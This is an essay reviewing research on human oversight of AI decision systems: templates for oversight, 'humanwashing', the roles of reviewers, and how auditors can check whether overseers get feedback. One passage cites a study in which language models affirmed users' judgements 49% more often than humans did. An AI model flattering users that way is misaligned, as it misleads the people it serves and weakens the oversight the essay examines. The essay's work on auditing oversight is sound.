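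Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two official overseers might each leave oversight to the other. So the template can uncover problems in a design, but the researchers don't report whether anyone caught more errors as a result.

They describe oversight as a control loop, in which people observe the system, act and then see what effect they had. Wilson and colleagues object to this language. Someone who controls a robot is in a loop, because the robot's sensors report the result of each command. But a decision system gets information from many sources, and the outcome doesn't usually flow back to those sources. Wilson and colleagues argue that phrases such as "human in the loop" hide this difference and make "humanwashing" possible.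 In humanwashing, a company mentions a human to make its system look safe, much as greenwashing makes a product look environmentally friendly. They advise asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

An auditor can settle much of this dispute for a particular system by checking whether its overseers learn how their decisions turned out. A loan officer who finds out which overrides were right is in a feedback loop, while a recruiter who never hears what became of rejected candidates mostly isn't. Gaube and colleagues themselves recommend giving overseers feedback on past outcomes.

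Wilson and colleagues also cite the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues to suggest that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The meta-analysis doesn't show this, since people gained more from a stronger machine than from a weaker one.

Some of the confusion comes from the terms, which Baum and Laux (2026) call "vexingly ambiguous" in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. As their title suggests, a person can help make a decision or correct one that a machine has made. An auditor needs to know which role the person has, because a loan officer who decides every application with the help of a score can make different errors from one who can only reverse automatic refusals.

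Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that research and the AI Act focus too much on the relationship between the machine and the person assigned to oversee it. In this account, professionals develop expertise by dealing with other people, so good oversight depends on reviewers' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. For example, a doctor who used to ask colleagues about difficult cases may stop asking when software gives confident answers, and over time may become less able to judge the software.

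Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. This makes it plausible that professionals who use AI oversee it less well, but it isn't evidence that they do.

Gaube and colleagues also consider teams and organisations, so their disagreement with Banks is partly one of emphasis, but it still affects what an auditor looks for. Their template covers each overseer's skills and authority, whereas Banks's account suggests asking how often reviewers consult each other and the developers, and whether they have done so less since they began using the machine.

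People who confer before they judge a case may make the same mistakes, so more consultation isn't always better. Reviewers could record their own judgements first and discuss the case afterwards, which would keep those judgements independent while still letting reviewers learn from each other.

Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be impossible when many AI agents interact, and suggest that developers may need to build guardrails into such systems before deployment. Under Green's proposal, a government agency that couldn't show that people can oversee such a system would have to justify using it on grounds other than human oversight.
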